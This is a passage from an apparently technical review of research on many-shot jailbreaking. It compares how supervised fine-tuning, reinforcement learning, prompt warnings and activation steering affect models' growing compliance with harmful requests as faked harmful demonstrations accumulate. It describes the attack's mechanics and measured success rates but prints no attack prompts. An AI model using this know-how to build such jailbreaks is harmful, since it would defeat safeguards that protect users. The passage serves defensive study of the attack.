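| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 61–63% | 99–100% |
| CREAK | 0.399 | 0.222 | 53% | 89% |
| LogiQA | 0.033 | 1.539 | 23% | 39% |

On the personality questions, the trained model eventually gave the demonstrated answer almost every time, while the base model did little better than chance. The trained model's best performance was also higher on both harmless tests. Training as an assistant therefore seems to have improved in-context learning of both harmless and malign answers, which is consistent with the shared-circuit hypothesis.

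HarmBench is the exception, and the only one of the six tests with requests the model should refuse. Its ceiling dropped from 85% to 39%, which, taken literally, means that training did more than lower the prior. But Arora and colleagues measured only the probability of one fixed opening phrase, and the trained model might have complied using different words. Their law also fitted the trained model's HarmBench results much less closely than its personality results, with an error of 19% of the mean value compared with about 2%.

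The efficiency figures are also hard to interpret because the evidence from each example depends on more than E. It equals E · log(p₁/p₂), where p₂ is the probability of the same response under the alternative task. On the personality tests, E was 2.4 to 4.2 times lower in the trained model, which by itself would suggest slower learning. But if training also lowered p₂ enough, each example could provide as much evidence as before. The paper lists E and p₁ for both models but not p₂. The fits are therefore better evidence that demonstrations can still overcome the lower prior than that training left learnability unchanged.

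### Training on many-shot prompts

Ordinary safety training might leave the slope unchanged because it contains few prompts with long runs of harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues therefore trained models on such prompts.

The supervised fine-tuning data consisted of prompts with 1 to 10 demonstrations. The demonstrated requests, the demonstrated replies and the final request could each be harmless or harmful, which gave eight combinations. The correct final reply was harmless in all eight. The test prompts had up to 30 demonstrations. As training continued to about a billion tokens, the intercept for harmful responses rose but the slope hardly changed.

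In a separate reinforcement learning experiment with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, the team took an ordinary mix of training prompts and replaced those meant to teach harmlessness with many-shot prompts of up to 10 demonstrations. This training again raised the intercept but did not reduce the slope.

For harmless replies, however, the same supervised training eventually reduced the slope to zero. Demonstrations of harmless replies at first made further harmless replies more likely, but after enough training they had no effect. Anil and colleagues explain that the model had already learned what harmless answers look like, so the examples added nothing.

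In-context learning may be intact despite this result, because a curve close to its floor K is flat whatever the value of α. A flat curve therefore has to be interpreted together with its height. When the harmless reply is already about as probable as it can be, the model has nothing left to learn from the demonstrations, but when a harmful reply stays improbable after many demonstrations, a flat curve means that they no longer affect it.

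Anil and colleagues didn't test whether their trained models could still learn an unfamiliar harmless task. Since the slope for harmful replies hardly changed, the shared-circuit hypothesis predicts no loss of that ability. Their experiment is therefore compatible with the hypothesis but is only a weak test of it.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery obtained a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Arora and colleagues had studied. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts in which the assistant in the demonstrations insulted users or answered harmful requests, followed by a proper final reply. They trained the model to predict only that final reply. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which the researchers included to preserve in-context learning.

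They tested the model on new examples of both behaviours and on two sets of harmful requests from sources not used in training. Each test used the longest prompts that fitted, with 28 or 48 demonstrations, and two other language models judged 100 responses per test.

| Test | Inappropriate responses before | Inappropriate responses after | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 96–97% | 0–3% | +0.001 |
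| Harmful requests, source used in training | 44–46% | 2% | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, first new source | 29% | 1% | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, second new source | 21–22% | 4% | +0.002 |

Fine-tuning flattened the slope on insults from −0.013 to practically zero. Judging by the intercepts and end points published with it, a slope of −0.013 lowers the NLL per token by about 3% with each doubling of the demonstrations. The slope also became significantly flatter on all three sets of harmful requests, and on the two new sources, adding demonstrations no longer made compliance more likely.

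The slope remained negative for requests from the source used in training. Ackerman and Panickssery extended the line and estimated that this model would begin to comply after about 256 demonstrations, which would need about four times its context window. For these requests, the training may have postponed the effect rather than removed it. The training worked less completely on familiar material than on new material, which is a little odd. One possible reason is that NLL covers every word of the response, so the demonstrations may still lower it by helping the model predict the style and vocabulary of answers from that source, even if they no longer make the model more willing to comply.

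The fine-tuned model could still learn from its prompt. The researchers gave it up to 64 examples, each pairing a sequence of 16 ones and zeros with a sequence of 16 "odds" and "evens", without explaining the rule. It did essentially as well as the original model on this task. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, it scored 7.73 and the original scored 7.85, a difference that chance could easily explain. It also refused significantly fewer harmless requests that looked harmful.

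### Why the two studies disagree

| | Anil and colleagues, supervised | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Up to about 1 billion tokens | About 4,000 examples |
| Demonstrations in training | 1–10 | 8–65 (insults) or 8–49 (harmful requests) |
| Demonstrations in tests | 1–30 | 0–48 |
| NLL | Total for the response | Average per token |
| Slope on harmful responses | Largely unchanged | Flatter or gone |

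The quantity of training can't explain the disagreement. Even if each of the 4,000 examples had filled Llama's context window, they would have totaled about 33 million tokens, a small fraction of what the other model received. Arora and colleagues suggest that safety training may leave knowledge of harmful tasks intact because developers use so much less computing power for it than for pretraining. But such a small fine-tuning run succeeded, which suggests that the kind of training data matters more than the amount, at least for this effect.

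The way NLL was measured is also unlikely to be the cause. Dividing a response's total NLL by its length moves the curve down on a log-log plot without changing its slope. Differences in length between responses complicate this slightly, but hardly enough to make a slope disappear. The fitting method could matter more. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines without a separate floor, so a higher floor could have produced some of the flattening with no change in α, but it could not have produced a positive slope.

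The number of demonstrations in the training prompts looks like a better explanation. Before any targeted training, Claude 2.0 gave harmful responses to at most about 1% of dangerous requests after 8 demonstrations. If the model in the supervised experiment behaved similarly, it already gave the right reply to most of its training prompts. Training could then improve its results by making harmless replies slightly more probable everywhere, which raises the intercept, with little pressure to learn to resist a long series of harmful examples. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts long enough to make Llama misbehave often but never tested it on longer ones, so it is unknown whether their flat slopes would continue beyond the training range.

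This explanation works less well for reinforcement learning. Anil and colleagues started from a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and expected it to produce some harmful replies for the scoring system to penalise, but the slope still did not change.

Ackerman and Panickssery point to their training data as an explanation. In half of their many-shot examples, they replaced the usual user and assistant markers with invented labels. They report that without these examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. Varied markers may have kept the model from learning to distrust only one format, which could explain why the training carried over to new sources of harmful requests. But Anil and colleagues found an unchanged slope on the same kinds of demonstrations they had used in training, where the model did not have to generalise to new material.

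The models also differ. Llama-3.1-8B is small, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that some of its resistance to demonstrations with invented markers comes from failing to interpret the markers. A larger model that learns more readily from its prompt might be harder to train this way. Nobody has tried both training methods on the same model, so we don't know how much prompt length, markers and model size each matter.

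### How far the result counts against a shared circuit

Ackerman and Panickssery's result contradicts the strongest form of the shared-circuit hypothesis, that no training could remove the harmful effect without damaging the useful one. In at least one model, light fine-tuning nearly eliminated harmful compliance at the longest prompt lengths tested, and the model still learned the parity task as well as before.

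The two effects could still share a circuit. Safety training may have left the attention heads that read the demonstrations unchanged, while teaching later layers to refuse in response to a series of harmful replies.

The positive slope on one of the new sources gives some support to this idea. There, the NLL of harmful responses rose by about 2% with each doubling of the demonstrations. If the model had simply stopped learning from harmful demonstrations, the curve should have been flat. A rising curve suggests that the model still took something from them and that it now pushed towards refusal. (The effect is small, and longer prompts might make such responses slightly harder to predict for some other reason.)

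Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to block the effect without retraining the model, by adding vectors to its internal activity that marked text as coming from the user or the assistant. They tried several vectors at many layers and strengths, but every version either reduced harmful compliance too little or also disrupted ordinary processing of the context. This result would be expected if harmful compliance and ordinary context processing depended on the same components, but it is weak evidence of that because a crude intervention can also disrupt two separate processes.

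A simpler intervention suggests that a model can still refuse even after a very long series of harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues placed written warnings before and after a prompt with 205 demonstrations, and Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses to requests about deception fell from 61% to 2%. Demonstrations of refusal at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 54%. The warnings did not change the model's weights, so the circuits that learn from demonstrations were still in place, and the warnings outweighed or redirected their effect. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings also made the model worse at harmless tasks.

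The evidence that ordinary in-context learning survived fine-tuning is thin. Only the parity task tested it directly, and the model had practised number sequences during training. That practice doesn't undermine the claim that one model can have both properties. But because of it, the result doesn't show whether training against harmful demonstrations would damage in-context learning if researchers did nothing to protect it. Nor does it show whether less similar abilities, such as learning to translate or to use unusual labels, survived equally well.

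The layout of the examples matters too. The number sequences in training appeared inside a single user message, as they would if a user were teaching the model a task, but harmful demonstrations often appeared as earlier assistant replies. The model may have learned to stop imitating its earlier replies but still learn from examples in a user's message. If the parity examples also appeared in a user's message, the test would not have shown whether the model had stopped imitating earlier replies.

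There was one sign that fine-tuning may have made the model's replies worse in long conversations. After a long series of harmless exchanges, the judges preferred the original model's reply in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists, which Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied conversations in the training data would fix. When the judges rated the replies one at a time, they found them equally appropriate. The difference is probably stylistic, but it appeared in long contexts, where damage to in-context learning would also be most likely to appear.

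### When harmless demonstrations stop encouraging compliance

Training can also change how harmless demonstrations affect a model's response to harmful requests. Dai and Patel studied this in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. They fitted the same regression as before to each version, so a positive β₂ again means harmless demonstrations raise harmful compliance.

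| Most recent stage of training | β₂ | Change in odds from 31 harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | × 1.38 |
| Preference optimisation | −0.011 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning, harmless demonstrations made harmful compliance more likely. If the model would otherwise comply with half of the harmful requests, 31 harmless demonstrations would raise that to about 58%. At this stage, the model seems to have partly generalised from answering harmless requests to answering all requests. The effect was no longer detectable after preference optimisation. The last stage, reinforcement learning, lowered compliance overall but did not bring the effect back.

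The final model still complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. Training therefore left at least some of the influence of harmful demonstrations on refusal, although it removed the influence of the other kind. This is consistent with the shared-circuit hypothesis, because the same attention heads could process both kinds of demonstration while later layers treat them differently.

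Nobody knows what changed inside the model. It may have stopped inferring a general willingness to comply from harmless exchanges, or it may still infer this but the inference no longer affects refusal. A general loss of in-context learning is unlikely, since the final version of OLMo still copied the format of demonstrated replies fairly often. Dai and Patel leave the question to future research on the model's internals.

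The comparison also can't show that preference optimisation itself was responsible. Each stage of OLMo's training used its own data, so the training examples may have mattered more than the algorithm. The harmless demonstrations were all ordinary chat requests, and the result comes from a single family of models.

GPT-OSS-20B may be another case in which training separated the two effects. Dai and Patel suspect that its developers trained it to resist harmful demonstrations. If they are right, and the model still learns harmless tasks normally, it would extend Ackerman and Panickssery's finding to a larger model and longer prompts. Dai and Patel's tests don't settle this because they all ended in harmful requests, so they show little about how well the model learns from examples when it has no reason to refuse.
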